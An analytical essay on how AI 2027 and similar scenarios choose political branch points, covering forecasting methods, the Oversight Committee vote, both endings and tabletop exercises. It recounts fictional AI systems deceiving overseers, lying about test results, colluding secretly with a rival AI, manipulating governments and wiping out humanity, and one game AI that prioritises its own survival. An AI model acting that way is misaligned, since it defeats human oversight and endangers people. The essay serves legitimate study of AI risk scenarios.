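# Author-chosen political branch points in AI 2027 and similar scenarios

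## What is a branching AI scenario, and who decides where it splits?

In forecasting, a scenario is a dated, step-by-step story of how the future could go, meant to be plausible. A branching scenario follows one line of events up to a moment called the branch point, then continues in two or more ways. Sometimes the path taken depends on a technical fact, such as whether a very large training run produces a reliable AI system. At a political branch point, it depends on what a human institution does, such as how a committee votes, whether a legislature passes a law, or whether a government issues an order or signs a treaty.

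The writers decide where the scenario splits. AI 2027, the best-known scenario of this kind, splits at a committee vote. Much of the technical story leading up to that vote is based on quantitative forecasts, but the vote itself is not.

### AI 2027 in brief

The AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit, published AI 2027 in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the work and wrote the scenario with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text in a livelier style.

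The story follows OpenBrain, an American company some months ahead of its rivals, and DeepCent, a Chinese one. Both are fictional, to avoid singling out a real firm. OpenBrain uses its AI systems to speed up its own research. By March 2027 the systems outdo the best human programmers, and superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, is months away. China steals a model. OpenBrain's researchers then find signs that their newest system is working against them, and in October 2027 a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to carry on. In the race ending, they carry on and the AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the slowdown ending, they fall back on safer systems and humans stay in control. *Our first project*, the AI Futures Project's launch post, described these branches as ending in AI takeover and in "utopia (sort of)".

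### A forecast and a story

Suppose a town wants to know when its half-built bridge will open. An engineer gives a 30 percent chance for 2027, 25 percent for 2028, 20 percent for 2029, 15 percent for 2030, and 10 percent for later or never. That list is a probability distribution, which divides 100 percent among all the possible answers.

A point forecast reduces the list to one date. The engineer could give the mode, the most likely year, which is 2027. Or she could give the median, the date by which the bridge has an even chance of being open. That falls in 2028, because the chances for 2027 and 2028 add up to 55 percent. Both answers are honest, and they differ because a bridge can open many years late but not very early.

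Suppose the local paper now prints a story in which the council releases the last of the money in March 2027, the steel arrives in June, and the mayor opens the bridge in November. This is a modal scenario, a story that follows the course its author thinks most likely. It is still probably wrong, because the engineer gave 2027 only a 30 percent chance, and each added detail, such as the month the steel arrives, makes the story less likely. A set of alternative scenarios would include a different story as well, such as one in which the council refuses the money and the bridge stays unfinished until 2030. Readers won't know what probability the paper assigns to either story unless the paper prints it.

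The AI Futures Project publishes both forecasts and scenarios. Its home page shows probability curves for when AI will fully automate software engineering, alongside links to the scenarios.

### The most likely year and the middle year

In a paragraph added to its foreword in November 2025, *AI 2027* explains that 2027 was its team's most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can), and that their medians were somewhat later. Kokotajlo and Lifland give the range of those medians in a footnote as 2028 to 2035. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the project began and had moved to 2028 by publication. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander explained that the team kept the old date because it was still the year Kokotajlo thought most likely, "and because it would be annoying to change".

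Newspapers later confused the two measures. When the team released a new forecasting model, several papers compared its median-based results with the old modal year and reported a large delay. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) is the team's correction. Lifland's figures in it show how much the mistake can matter. His median for AGI was 2031 in April 2025 and 2035 in January 2026, a slip of four years. Anyone who measured from the 2027 in the title would have counted eight. (The January figures are not the team's latest. A note at the head of the same post points to a later update, which gives its views as of April 2026.)

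The idea of a mode is clear for a single year but doesn't quite carry over to a whole story. Lifland described the difficulty in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview. If something very strange has a 3 percent chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the most likely event for the month will write "nothing strange" every time. Over the 30 months from April 2025 to October 2027, though, the chance of at least one strange event is about 60 percent. A story built from the most likely months is therefore calmer than the future its author expects. Lifland said the team tried to avoid this without working out a precise rule, and that it probably should have let more strange things happen.

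This matters especially for politics, because a drastic government intervention is plausibly unlikely in any given month but much more likely over several years. According to Lifland, the team wrote what it thought most likely on the large questions, including how involved the government gets, and then filled in details it knew were individually improbable.

### Calculated numbers and chosen events

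Some of the story's details are model output, meaning numbers or dates calculated from stated assumptions. One example is the research progress multiplier, which measures how many times faster AI research advances with AI help than without it. At a multiplier of 5, a company makes as much progress in one week as it would have made in five weeks without AI. The multiplier covers only progress from better methods, not from added computing power, which the authors estimate accounts for about half of total progress.

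Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, show how to get a date from such a number. They assume that a "superhuman coder" arrives in March 2027. This is an AI that does the programming side of AI research better, faster and more cheaply than the best human programmer. They guess that it makes writing code about 100 times faster. Researchers must still choose experiments, wait for them to run and interpret the results, so Kokotajlo and Lifland settle on a much smaller speedup for overall progress, a factor of 5.

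Next they estimate how long human researchers alone would need to get from the superhuman coder to an AI as good as the best human AI researcher. They put it at about four years, with a 15 percent chance that the superhuman coder already qualifies. At 5 times normal speed, four years of work would take under ten months. At 25 times, the multiplier they assign to the superhuman researcher, it would take about two months. The simulation moves gradually from the lower speed to the higher one and gives a median of 0.3 years, which puts this milestone in July 2027. They repeat the procedure for two further milestones.

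| Milestone | Multiplier | Simulated date: median (80% interval) | Date in the race ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | March 2027 (assumed) | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | December 2027 |

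These figures are uncertain estimates. The last interval runs from 2027 to beyond 2100, and in December 2025 the authors added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". They also did not copy every result into the story, where the superhuman coder has a multiplier of 4 and superintelligence arrives four months before the simulated median. On AXRP, Lifland said that this forecast influenced the spacing of the milestones but served mainly to explain the team's reasoning, whereas the team used its estimates of computing power almost directly in the text. Still, anyone who thinks that human researchers would need ten years for the first step, rather than four, can change that input and see how the date changes.

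The committee vote in AI 2027 is an author-set event, meaning the writers included it because they judged it fitting, not because a quantitative model produced it. In the story, the White House expands an existing contract with OpenBrain to create a joint Oversight Committee. Kokotajlo and Lifland say in a footnote on that contract that they are "not at all confident" it is the most likely way to finance such a collaboration, and that they picked something specific to be concrete. No equation gives the probability that such a committee would exist or predicts how its members would vote.

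The model of when a superhuman coder arrives could not have produced a political branch point either. Before running it, the forecasters assumed "no government or self-imposed slowdown", according to *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, the supplement that describes the model.

Writers also choose technical events by hand. The AI in AI 2027 ends up with one particular set of goals, and Lifland recalled on AXRP that the team gave that exact outcome a probability of maybe 10 or 20 percent. They wanted to show a specific outcome, and every specific outcome was unlikely. So the authors may have a rough probability in mind for an event they choose, but readers can't work it out from the story and will only know it if the authors state it somewhere.

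### The chance of a step and the chance of a path

A forecast that assumes no government slowdown gives conditional probabilities. A conditional probability is the chance of an event given that certain earlier events have happened or, as here, have not happened. It can differ greatly from the overall chance of the same event.

Suppose the engineer in the bridge example thinks the council has a 60 percent chance of releasing the money, and that if it does, the bridge has a 50 percent chance of opening in 2027. Without the money, the bridge cannot open that year. The chance that the council releases the money and the bridge then opens in 2027 is 0.6 times 0.5, or 30 percent. This is a path probability, the chance that one particular sequence of events happens, and it is found by multiplying the conditional chances of the steps. The engineer's original 30 percent forecast for 2027 came from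 this calculation, so it already included a guess about what the council would do.

If she had left out the council and assumed the money would come through, she would have reported 50 percent for 2027. That figure is correct if the money comes through, but it would badly mislead anyone who missed the assumption.

If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80 percent chance given the ones before it, the complete sequence has about an 11 percent chance. A long modal scenario can therefore be unlikely as a whole even when every step is likely. AI 2027 concedes something close to this in its foreword, which says that being concrete "means depicting one of many possible futures".

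### Predicting, exploring, recommending

People can use the same fork for different purposes. In the bridge town, the engineer might split her story at the council vote because she thinks the vote determines the date. An ambulance service might use the same split to check that its routes work with or without a bridge. A campaigner might write only the path that follows a yes vote, to show councillors what they would be voting for.

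These uses match a standard classification in futures research. *Scenario types and techniques* (2006) sorts scenarios by whether the user needs to know what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a chosen target. The classification also allows one study to contain several types.

I think AI 2027 is such a mixture on any reading of its two endings, though it states a single purpose: "Our goal is predictive accuracy." The team wrote the race ending first, following what seemed most plausible to them, then went back to the branch point and asked what would most likely lead from there to an outcome in which humans stay in control. The resulting slowdown ending is still a kind of prediction, but its result was fixed in advance, and Kokotajlo and Lifland note that this made it harder to write. Lifland told AXRP that the team included it because they wanted to see what success would look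 like and worried that a single ending would make them seem more confident than they were. Neither reason required the slowdown to be as likely as the race.

*The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, uses branches for exploration. It has five scenarios with two endings each. CFG varied how fast AI improves and whether one actor or many control it, and chose the resulting scenarios partly as "diverse jumping-off points" against which officials can test their policies. In "Plateau", the branch point is technical. A company stakes everything on one enormous training run. In one ending the run disappoints and AI ends up only modestly useful; in the other it succeeds and the technology spreads faster than anyone can secure it. A policymaker can learn from the two endings without believing that either is probable, provided that they differ enough to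 expose different weaknesses in a policy.

The AI Futures Project itself turned to recommendation in 2026 with *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence. The team calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction", but considers it plausible enough to aim for.

All of these works tell detailed, dated stories on a web page, and the layout does not show whether the writers expected the events, wanted them, or merely found them instructive. The writers usually state their purpose in a foreword or launch post. AI 2027 also has a box at the fork, headed "The slowdown ending is not a recommendation". There the authors write that they think slowing down is a better choice than racing, but that they do not endorse many of the decisions people make afterwards in either branch.

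## What happens at the branch point in AI 2027?

AI 2027 splits in October 2027, but the events that force a decision begin inside OpenBrain a month earlier. The company has a new system, Agent-4, which does AI research better than any human. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of it at about 50 times human thinking speed, and every week they make roughly as much algorithmic progress as human researchers would make in a year. OpenBrain also relies on Agent-4 for its cybersecurity. The developers don't yet know that Agent-4 is misaligned, with goals other than the ones they tried to give it in training.

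### From a memo to a committee

Agent-3, an older system, helps monitor Agent-4, and researchers have tests that detect some of what goes on inside the new system. In September the tests give odd results. Any one of them could be an accident, but together they suggest that Agent-4 is working against the people in charge of it. The safety researchers explain their concerns in an internal memo. They want to stop using Agent-4 until they can finish more tests, and meanwhile have Agent-3 design a system that humans can understand, even if that system is less capable. OpenBrain's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind.

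A footnote to AI 2027 calls it "very plausible" that nobody would have caught the system. Agent-4 is already somewhat better than humans at the relevant work, and the authors were unsure how much effort or expertise a real company would put into checking it. If nobody notices, there is no memo to leak and no vote. The political branch point therefore depends on an earlier technical event that could easily have gone the other way, and AI 2027 depicts only one outcome of that event.

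In October a whistleblower leaks the memo to the New York Times, and the public hears about Agent-4 for the first time. The article also describes the system's capabilities, including its dangerous knowledge of biological weapons and its ability to automate most white-collar jobs. OpenBrain was already unpopular. In July, when it released a cheaper system to the public, 25 percent of Americans approved of the company and 60 percent disapproved. The leak sets off a massive backlash, which Chinese and Russian propaganda bots amplify, and 20 percent of Americans now name AI as the country's most important problem. Congress subpoenas administration officials, OpenBrain executives and members of the safety team. Many legislators, especially in the opposition party, say that stopping AI is their top priority, some because of jobs and others because of misalignment or dangerous capabilities. European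 leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them.

The White House was already nervous because the speed of progress had repeatedly surprised it over the past year. It now also fears that OpenBrain is becoming too powerful. It considers replacing the company's CEO with someone it trusts, but backs off when employees protest. Instead it amends its contract with OpenBrain to create the Oversight Committee, where several government employees sit alongside the company's leaders. It then tells the public that the company was out of control but now has proper oversight.

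Congress is issuing subpoenas, but the decision goes to this committee because AI 2027 assumes that only the executive branch is in a position to make it. A note on an earlier chapter describes the executive branch as basically the only actor that can still stop OpenBrain, and describes Congress and the courts as too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and too far out of the loop. The public and Congress can therefore influence the decision only by putting pressure on the committee.

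Both endings share one account of the discovery, the leak, the backlash and the committee, which readers reach before choosing an ending.

### The case put to the committee

The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. They argue that years of progress are happening in weeks and that the whole project now depends on a system that may be misaligned. They warn of a serious chance that AI takes over if OpenBrain keeps trusting it.

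Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would give up America's lead. They see only two ways to slow down without losing the lead. The government could sabotage the Chinese project, which would probably require physical attacks, or it could negotiate a last-minute treaty. Both seem extreme and unlikely. The CEO pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise, in which Agent-4 gets some additional safety training and closer monitoring while OpenBrain continues at nearly full speed.

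Much depends on whether a slowdown would give China the lead. The worry has some basis, since in a two-month pause at September's pace OpenBrain would lose about as much algorithmic progress as human researchers could make in eight years. But in August the White House had drawn up a contingency plan to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the President direct private industry for national defense, to take the datacenters of trailing American companies and give them to OpenBrain. That would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 percent to 50 percent, compared with DeepCent's 10 percent. Nobody mentions this plan in the October debate, though in the slowdown ending the President carries it out a month later.

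According to the summary on the AI 2027 site, the OpenBrain leaders and senior defense officials making the decision also "stand to lose a lot of power" if they slow the research down. The October chapter doesn't list this among the arguments, presumably because nobody would make that argument openly.

The summary also makes the warning look stronger than it is in the full story. In the summary, researchers discover before the branch point that their AI has been lying about the results of research into its own inner workings. In the full story, they have only suspicious test results when the committee votes, and they establish the lie later, after investigating in the slowdown ending. With proof of the lie, the committee would have found it harder to call the evidence inconclusive.

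### Two votes in the same circumstances

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue using Agent-4 internally. In the slowdown ending, it votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. If all the members vote, there are ten of them, and two people changing their minds make the difference between the endings. (The matching margins are part of the story, and nothing suggests that the authors meant them as odds.)

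AI 2027 gives two reasons for the slowdown vote, "immense public pressure" and the members' own fears of misalignment, but none for the race vote. A reader has to infer those from the debate and from what OpenBrain does next, which is to announce extra safety measures much like those the CEO proposed. These amount to some retraining and a change to the written rules for the system's behavior. The warning signs disappear but the underlying problem remains, and company leaders are "all-too-easily convinced" that they have dealt with it.

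Public pressure and fear, the stated reasons for slowing down, are both present before the split. In the October chapter, which both endings share, 20 percent of Americans already call AI the country's most important problem, and many people in the administration are uncertain and scared. A footnote in the slowdown ending gives the same 20 percent and adds that AI has topped Gallup's poll on the question for the first time. The argument for racing is also the same in both endings, because DeepCent is two months behind whichever way the committee votes. Public pressure and fear may explain why six people choose to slow down in one ending, but they can't explain why only four do so in the other.

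AI 2027 starts both endings from the same world and changes the committee's vote. It could instead have given the committee a better reason to change its mind in one ending, such as a clearer test result or a Chinese rival that was further behind. The advantage of keeping the world the same is that the differences between the endings follow from the decision and from whatever the scenario adds afterwards. But comparing the two votes doesn't show what would persuade such a committee to slow down.

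### The decisions that follow

The vote is only the first of several political choices, and the two endings handle some of the later ones in surprisingly similar ways.

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Committee vote, October 2027 | 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 | 6–4 to slow down and reassess |
| Rival American companies | No merger | President merges their projects into OpenBrain, November 2027 |
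| China wants a pause or mutual slowdown | President refuses, November 2027 | Diplomats reach no agreement, December 2027 |
| Superintelligence arrives | December 2027 | April 2028 |
| US–China deal | 2029 | July 2028 |
| What lies behind the deal | Two misaligned AIs protect their own interests | An aligned American AI bargains with a misaligned Chinese one |

In the race ending, Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests. By November the Oversight Committee has given Agent-5 more autonomy. DeepCent is three months behind, and China is desperate for both countries to agree to slow down. The Chinese leader understands that advanced AI could let the United States bring down his government, and his own safety experts have frightened him by arguing that these systems are misaligned. He offers "unprecedented concessions" for a treaty to pause, and most of the American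 public supports negotiating. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why he would stop when he is winning, and he nods and lets the race continue.

This refusal could have been another branch point. According to the next chapter, December 2027 was probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future, so the President refuses just before that chance disappears. A reader who thinks China's fear and public support would have led him to negotiate could accept the October vote as written and still reject the ending.

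The backlash also fades quickly. In October legislators want to stop AI, and in November the public wants talks, but by the holidays the mood is one of "incredible optimism", with a booming economy, friendlier politics and impressive new apps. AI 2027 explains the change by making the AI extremely useful and extremely good at politics, while the people who still warn about it have no proof. During 2028 each country's AI persuades its military that the other side is building terrifying weapons. The arms race ends in 2029 with a peace deal, under which both countries replace their systems with a jointly designed AI called Consensus-1. It serves the two misaligned AIs that designed it, although the human leaders think it will serve both nations. In 2030 it wipes out humanity.

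### What the slowdown vote changes

After voting to slow down, the committee leaves Agent-4 running at first but cuts off its copies' shared memory, so that they can no longer coordinate easily. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside safety researchers, which gives it about five times as much expertise, and they find enough evidence to convince the company's leaders that Agent-4 must be shut down. AI 2027 describes this as "far more than enough evidence for most people". The replacement, Safer-1, writes out its reasoning in English so that people can read it. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but the researchers can now see how. It speeds up AI research by a factor of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4.

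As opponents of slowing down had warned, OpenBrain loses its lead. By December the American and Chinese systems are about equally capable. The United States stays in the race by merging its AI projects. In November the President negotiates with the heads of the other American AI companies and uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the top five trailing projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This depends on the companies' cooperation. They don't sue, and they accept token payments for the computing power in return for a place in the combined project. AI 2027 warns in an earlier footnote that the plan would be "a huge political and legal nightmare" if the CEOs resisted.

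OpenBrain now has five times as much computing power as DeepCent, and China fears that it will never catch up. It wants a mutual slowdown and considers going to war if it can't get one. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint international project and an international regulator. Both countries have been working on ways to check that the other isn't cheating, and an appendix describes possible methods, such as having inspectors confirm that chips are switched off or building monitoring devices into the chips. The obstacle is political, because neither government wants to look as though it is giving in and neither quite trusts the inspections. AI 2027 gives the outcome as "Nothing," and the United States tightens its export controls instead.

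A second chance comes in February 2028, when OpenBrain's latest system lays out three strategies for the President: hold back and let China get ahead, race for a decisive advantage, or make a compromise that would reduce the risk of war and leave more time to handle the technology safely. He chooses to race, under the slogan "We win, they lose." He reasons that China might not go to war, and that if it does, the two sides can probably reach a deal before anyone uses nuclear weapons.

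The slowdown vote changes how OpenBrain treats its own AI but barely changes American policy toward China. Chinese overtures fail in August, before the story splits, and the President later passes up a deal in both endings. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028, only four months later than in the race ending, and some of the safety researchers beg for more time but don't get it.

The July deal begins when the Chinese AI system, DeepCent-2, secretly approaches its American counterpart, Safer-4, and admits that it doesn't care about China at all. The two divide the resources of space, with the larger share going to the American side, and DeepCent-2 lets Safer-4 do more or less as it likes on Earth. They also write a second, public treaty that appears to give both governments almost everything they want. Safer-4 tells the White House about both agreements, while Chinese leaders hear only about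 the public one. Both governments accept, partly because their AIs convincingly argue that each side can verify the other's compliance, and partly because people are uneasy about the speed of change and want a deal.

The public treaty works by replacing hardware. The two systems design a new AI whose overriding purpose is to enforce the agreement, along with chips that can run nothing else. Each country swaps its old chips for the new ones at about the same pace, over several months, so that neither gains by backing out halfway. Nobody has to find every hidden datacenter, because once most of a country's chips run the new AI, a government that wanted to break the treaty would first have to overcome the AI running its own infrastructure. The new AI has the same name as the one in the race ending, Consensus-1, and comes about in much the same way, except that one of the AIs behind it is now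 aligned with some humans.

The committee, which by now includes the President, has final authority over the AI. Before the 2028 election, it gives both parties equal access to the AI, partly because some members are idealistic and partly because others might blow the whistle if it didn't. The Vice President, who was trailing badly in March, wins easily after the treaty. Two years later, pro-democracy protests in China grow into a bloodless coup that the AIs had planned for years, and countries join a world government that the United States obviously controls. In an appendix, AI 2027 considers whether the committee would eventually give up its power or use it to end democracy, and calls both plausible.

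### Writing toward a better outcome

AI 2027's race ending was drafted one period at a time by repeatedly asking what would happen next. The completed draft was scrapped and restarted many times. AI 2027 says this process wasn't aimed at any particular ending. The project also included tabletop exercises and consultations with experts. The slowdown ending, which did have an intended outcome, also went through several versions, and the team found it harder to write because they were "starting from a rather difficult situation".

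The finished slowdown ending needs a lot to go right after the vote. Agent-4 runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity, yet it doesn't stop the company from cutting off its memory. Researchers then find a training method that produces an aligned system by January 2028, about three months after the vote. The rival CEOs cooperate, China threatens war but doesn't start one, and enough committee members want a fair election. In a note at the end, AI 2027 acknowledges that the ending "makes optimistic technical alignment assumptions" and describes it as a best guess at how people might muddle through with the help of luck, rude awakenings and "virtuous people winning power struggles".

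Some sympathetic readers thought even that was generous. One was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about the risks of advanced AI. Its *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) praised the project warmly but called the race ending "the only realistic path presented" and found "wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown ending. It added, in the project's defense, that the slowdown ending "isn't meant to be realistic". That is fair as a comment on the ending's likelihood but goes a little too far, because AI 2027 did try to present the most believable route to the outcome its authors wanted.

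Other writers have identified the shutdown of Agent-4 as a weak point. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026) departs from the slowdown ending at that point and gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors, each only a month behind. Both changes would make a slowdown harder, because a committee vote may not stop a system that resists, and companies that close to the lead would have less reason to accept a merger on OpenBrain's terms.

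AI 2027 makes a more general admission at the branch point, in a box headed "Our uncertainty continues to increase". It says that the story from there on relies on guesses about the strategy of systems more capable than the best humans in most domains, which is like predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. The scenario includes the details anyway, because a story that said only that the AI finds some way to win would lose much of its value. AI 2027 also says that its authors explored many other branches and aren't particularly attached to this one. The warning applies to both endings, including the one they found more plausible.

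*AI 2027* says that its slowdown ending is not a recommendation, and that its authors would later set out their own, quite different policies. In that ending, the President gives half of the world's AI computing power to a single project under one small committee. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), *AI 2040*, the recommendation the same authors published in 2026, instead calls for spreading power across more companies and countries. It also calls for more transparency from AI companies.

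### How can both endings be predictions?

The foreword's goal of predictive accuracy is hard to reconcile with an ending whose outcome the authors fixed in advance. The foreword may have been written mainly with the race ending in mind. A footnote there denies any attempt at a self-fulfilling prophecy and adds, "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass!" That hope makes sense for the race ending, in which everyone dies, but is odd for the slowdown ending, which the authors expect to be very positive for most people in the long run. However, the note at the end of the slowdown ending explicitly calls the scenario a forecast.

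The best way to reconcile these statements is to treat the two endings as different kinds of forecast. The race ending describes what is most likely to happen after October 2027. The slowdown ending is a conditional forecast, describing how humans would most likely stay in control after that date if they do. It can be accurate about the most believable route to a good outcome even if a good outcome is unlikely.

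A made-up example shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose the story could continue from the committee meeting in 100 equally likely ways. The committee carries on in 80 of them, and humans keep control in only 2 of those. It slows down in the other 20, and humans keep control in 6. A writer answering the first question should have the committee carry on, because that is what it usually does. A writer answering the second should have it slow down, because 6 of the 8 continuations in which humans keep control begin that way, even though a slowdown is unlikely and usually fails.

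The starting point restricts the second answer further. The authors looked for a good outcome that begins with a misaligned Agent-4 and a divided committee in October 2027, but the most likely good future might not include that meeting. AI 2027 suggests one alternative. In the part of the story that both endings share, OpenBrain's systems stop reasoning in readable English in the spring of 2027. AI 2027 acknowledges that this might not happen, and says that if the systems kept thinking in English, misalignment would be much easier to notice and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".

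## Where did the political guesses in AI 2027 come from?

The AI Futures Project published five supporting forecasts with AI 2027 to justify predictions that the story couldn't explain in full. The project's *Research* page lists them, and none is about politics.

| Forecast | What the team tried to estimate |
|---|---|
| Compute | How much AI computing power companies will have, and how many copies of an AI they could run on it |
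| Timelines | When a company will first build a superhuman coder |
| Takeoff | How long it will then take to reach superintelligence |
| AI goals | Which goals superhuman AI might end up with, whatever its developers intended |
| Security | How well companies can protect their models and research secrets from theft |

The security forecast comes closest to politics, because it covers whether spies could steal a model, and the likely thieves include the Chinese government. It doesn't cover how an American president would respond to a theft.

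The AI goals forecast began as a list of hypotheses rather than a calculation. Lifland recalled on AXRP that the team didn't know what goals the AI would have, so they wrote out the possibilities. The most likely one went into the story. The team could have listed the White House's options in the same way.

Publishing a forecast also lets other people check it. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, made independent estimates for timelines, takeoff and revenue, according to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page. In May 2025 Lifland revised the timelines model in response to feedback, according to a note in the AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast*. That December the team replaced both the timelines and takeoff models. Their replacement, described in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), puts full automation of coding about three to five years later, largely because it assumes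 AI will speed up research less before then. Nobody can update the political guesses in this way, because no model produced them.

### Asking people in Washington

In *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, the journalist Jasmine Sun (2025) told Kokotajlo that much of the story depends on politics, yet she had seen no political forecast to match the ones for computing power or takeoff. Kokotajlo replied that the team had asked about a hundred experts for comments, including think-tank staff in Washington, congressional staffers and AI policy specialists. Co-author Thomas Larsen had also worked on AI policy in Washington. The team asked these people how they thought things were shaping up. "And nobody knows," Kokotajlo said. "We just picked the best guess and ran with that."

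He warned against reading too much into the results. The Vice President wins the 2028 election in the slowdown ending, but the team wasn't confident that JD Vance would even run. The team also thought the first draft would have to predict the 2024 winner, until they realized that the election would be over before publication.

The experts understandably couldn't settle these questions. A congressional staffer knows how a bill moves and what worries legislators this year, but nobody has seen a government decide whether to switch off an AI that does better research than any human. The experts' advice was probably more useful on how Washington works than on how a committee would vote in October 2027.

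One of the guesses proved wrong before publication. Kokotajlo recalled that in an earlier draft, SB 1047 became law. This California bill would have imposed safety requirements on developers of the largest AI models, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. The published story has basically no meaningful AI regulation, which Kokotajlo described as the team "reading the tea leaves on the trends". The change was reasonable, but if the governor had signed the bill, the same team using the same method might well have written a more regulated 2027.

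### Working out what each side wants

Other guesses came from thinking about incentives. While working at OpenAI, Kokotajlo wrote an unpublished scenario and realized that companies a few months behind the leader would have a reason to demand regulation. In AI 2027, the trailing companies do this in July 2027, but OpenBrain already has the President's support. Lifland told AXRP that OpenBrain keeps the White House informed because hiding its most capable systems would damage a relationship it needs if officials found out later.

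The length of the slowdown also depended on what the writers found believable. According to Lifland, the team tried for a while to write a good ending that would still work if two or three months weren't enough to solve alignment, but they struggled to make it realistic because it needed geopolitical assumptions they found very hard to justify. The short slowdown therefore reflects a judgment about what governments would tolerate, and doesn't mean the team expected the safety work to take only that long.

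The writers used the same kind of judgment to exclude Congress and the courts. In *Footnotes*, Kokotajlo and Lifland dismiss them as too slow and too far out of the loop, but that note is about February 2027, when OpenBrain's best system is still secret. By the October vote, a newspaper has published the safety memo and Congress is issuing subpoenas, so legislators are no longer so far out of the loop.

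The guess that Congress would be too slow rests partly on a technical guess about how fast AI improves. In the story, seven months pass between the arrival of the superhuman coder and the committee vote, and Congress would struggle to pass a major law in that time. But AI 2027 calls it plausible that the progress it describes over 2027 could happen up to five times slower or faster. Those seven months would become almost three years at the slowest speed, long enough for hearings, a bill and a presidential election, and six weeks at the fastest, when even the committee might not have time to form.

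### Acting out the story

The team also ran tabletop exercises, games in which people play governments, companies and AI systems and decide what each does next. A game takes four hours and works with 8 to 14 players. Past players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staffers, and journalists. More than a dozen games informed AI 2027, and the AI Futures Project reports more than 30 games in total.

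Play begins in April 2027 in the story, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. The team chose this moment because it was the last one that felt "anywhere close to a robust prediction", and because they thought major government intervention was unlikely before then. Players therefore can't regulate the company in 2026 or prevent the theft.

In *a crisis simulation changed how i think about ai risk*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler described a game with a dozen people. One played the President, another his chief of staff, and a third everyone who works on AI safety. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, during which AI improved at the pace set by AI 2027. The players chose what their characters would do, and a facilitator from the team guided the game. Adler played the AI and rolled dice at the start to find out what it valued. His AI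 wasn't evil, but it would put its own survival ahead of doing right by humanity if it had to choose.

The organizers use dice to put odds on a technical unknown, but the person playing the President decides whether to slow down, without a dice roll.

Kokotajlo told Sun that when the team reached the strangest parts of 2027, it stopped writing to run several games. The team considered turning one of them directly into the scenario but decided to write its own story and borrow ideas from the games. His favorite idea was a reliable lie detector for humans, which players in one game had their AI build. The American and Chinese leaders could then be asked every day whether anyone was violating a treaty, which made a treaty much easier to trust. The President also used the detector to test people's loyalty, and the results led to a coup and a countercoup.

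AI 2027 has no such crisis in Washington. In a footnote to the 2028 deal, it considers whether the White House could use a lie detector to convince China that China's AI is misaligned. It concludes that this probably wouldn't work, because China wouldn't trust a detector built by American AI, and China's own AI might sabotage a Chinese one. The players had used the same invention to make a treaty possible. Both outcomes are plausible, but readers can't treat the published story as a record of what people did in the games.

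### Why a tally wouldn't be a probability

There have been more than 30 games, but the AI Futures Project's public summary doesn't give the number in which players slowed down or made a deal with China. According to the summary, most games end with superintelligence, governments are sometimes "asleep at the wheel", Taiwan is sometimes invaded, and a few games escalate to a world war. The number of slowdowns can't be inferred from how many games end with superintelligence, because the slowdown ending of AI 2027 also leads to superintelligence.

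Intelligence Rising, an older game about an AI race, has a larger published record. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues drew on the experience of people who had run 43 games over almost 200 hours. Players typically form four teams representing governments and technology companies. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) quotes the developers' finding that "a race dynamic generally emerges between tech firms", which stress safety to governments but often give it low priority internally. In the games, governments that believe they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying its AI.

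The first finding resembles OpenBrain's quick fixes in the race ending. The finding about force fits AI 2027 less well, because the Pentagon and Chinese officials both consider attacks but neither ending includes a war between the two countries. Players of Intelligence Rising seem to have chosen force often enough for the developers to report it as a pattern.

RAND, an American research organization, has run games that look more like the Oversight Committee. In its Day After AGI exercises, players take the roles of the senior officials who advise the President on national security. They hear about an AI crisis, discuss options their staffs have prepared and recommend a response. One report covers four runs of the exercise.

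Four runs can't establish much. Even if half of all groups would choose to slow down, there would be a 1 in 16 chance that four in a row carried on. With 30 games, if players slowed down in ten, the underlying rate could still plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 50 percent. That estimate assumes that the games all had the same rules and didn't influence one another. Intelligence Rising alone has had five versions, including an online role-playing game and an educational board game. According to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, a page by the Cambridge research center involved in the project, the game is meant to let decision-makers "stress-test their assumptions", which doesn't require consistent rules.

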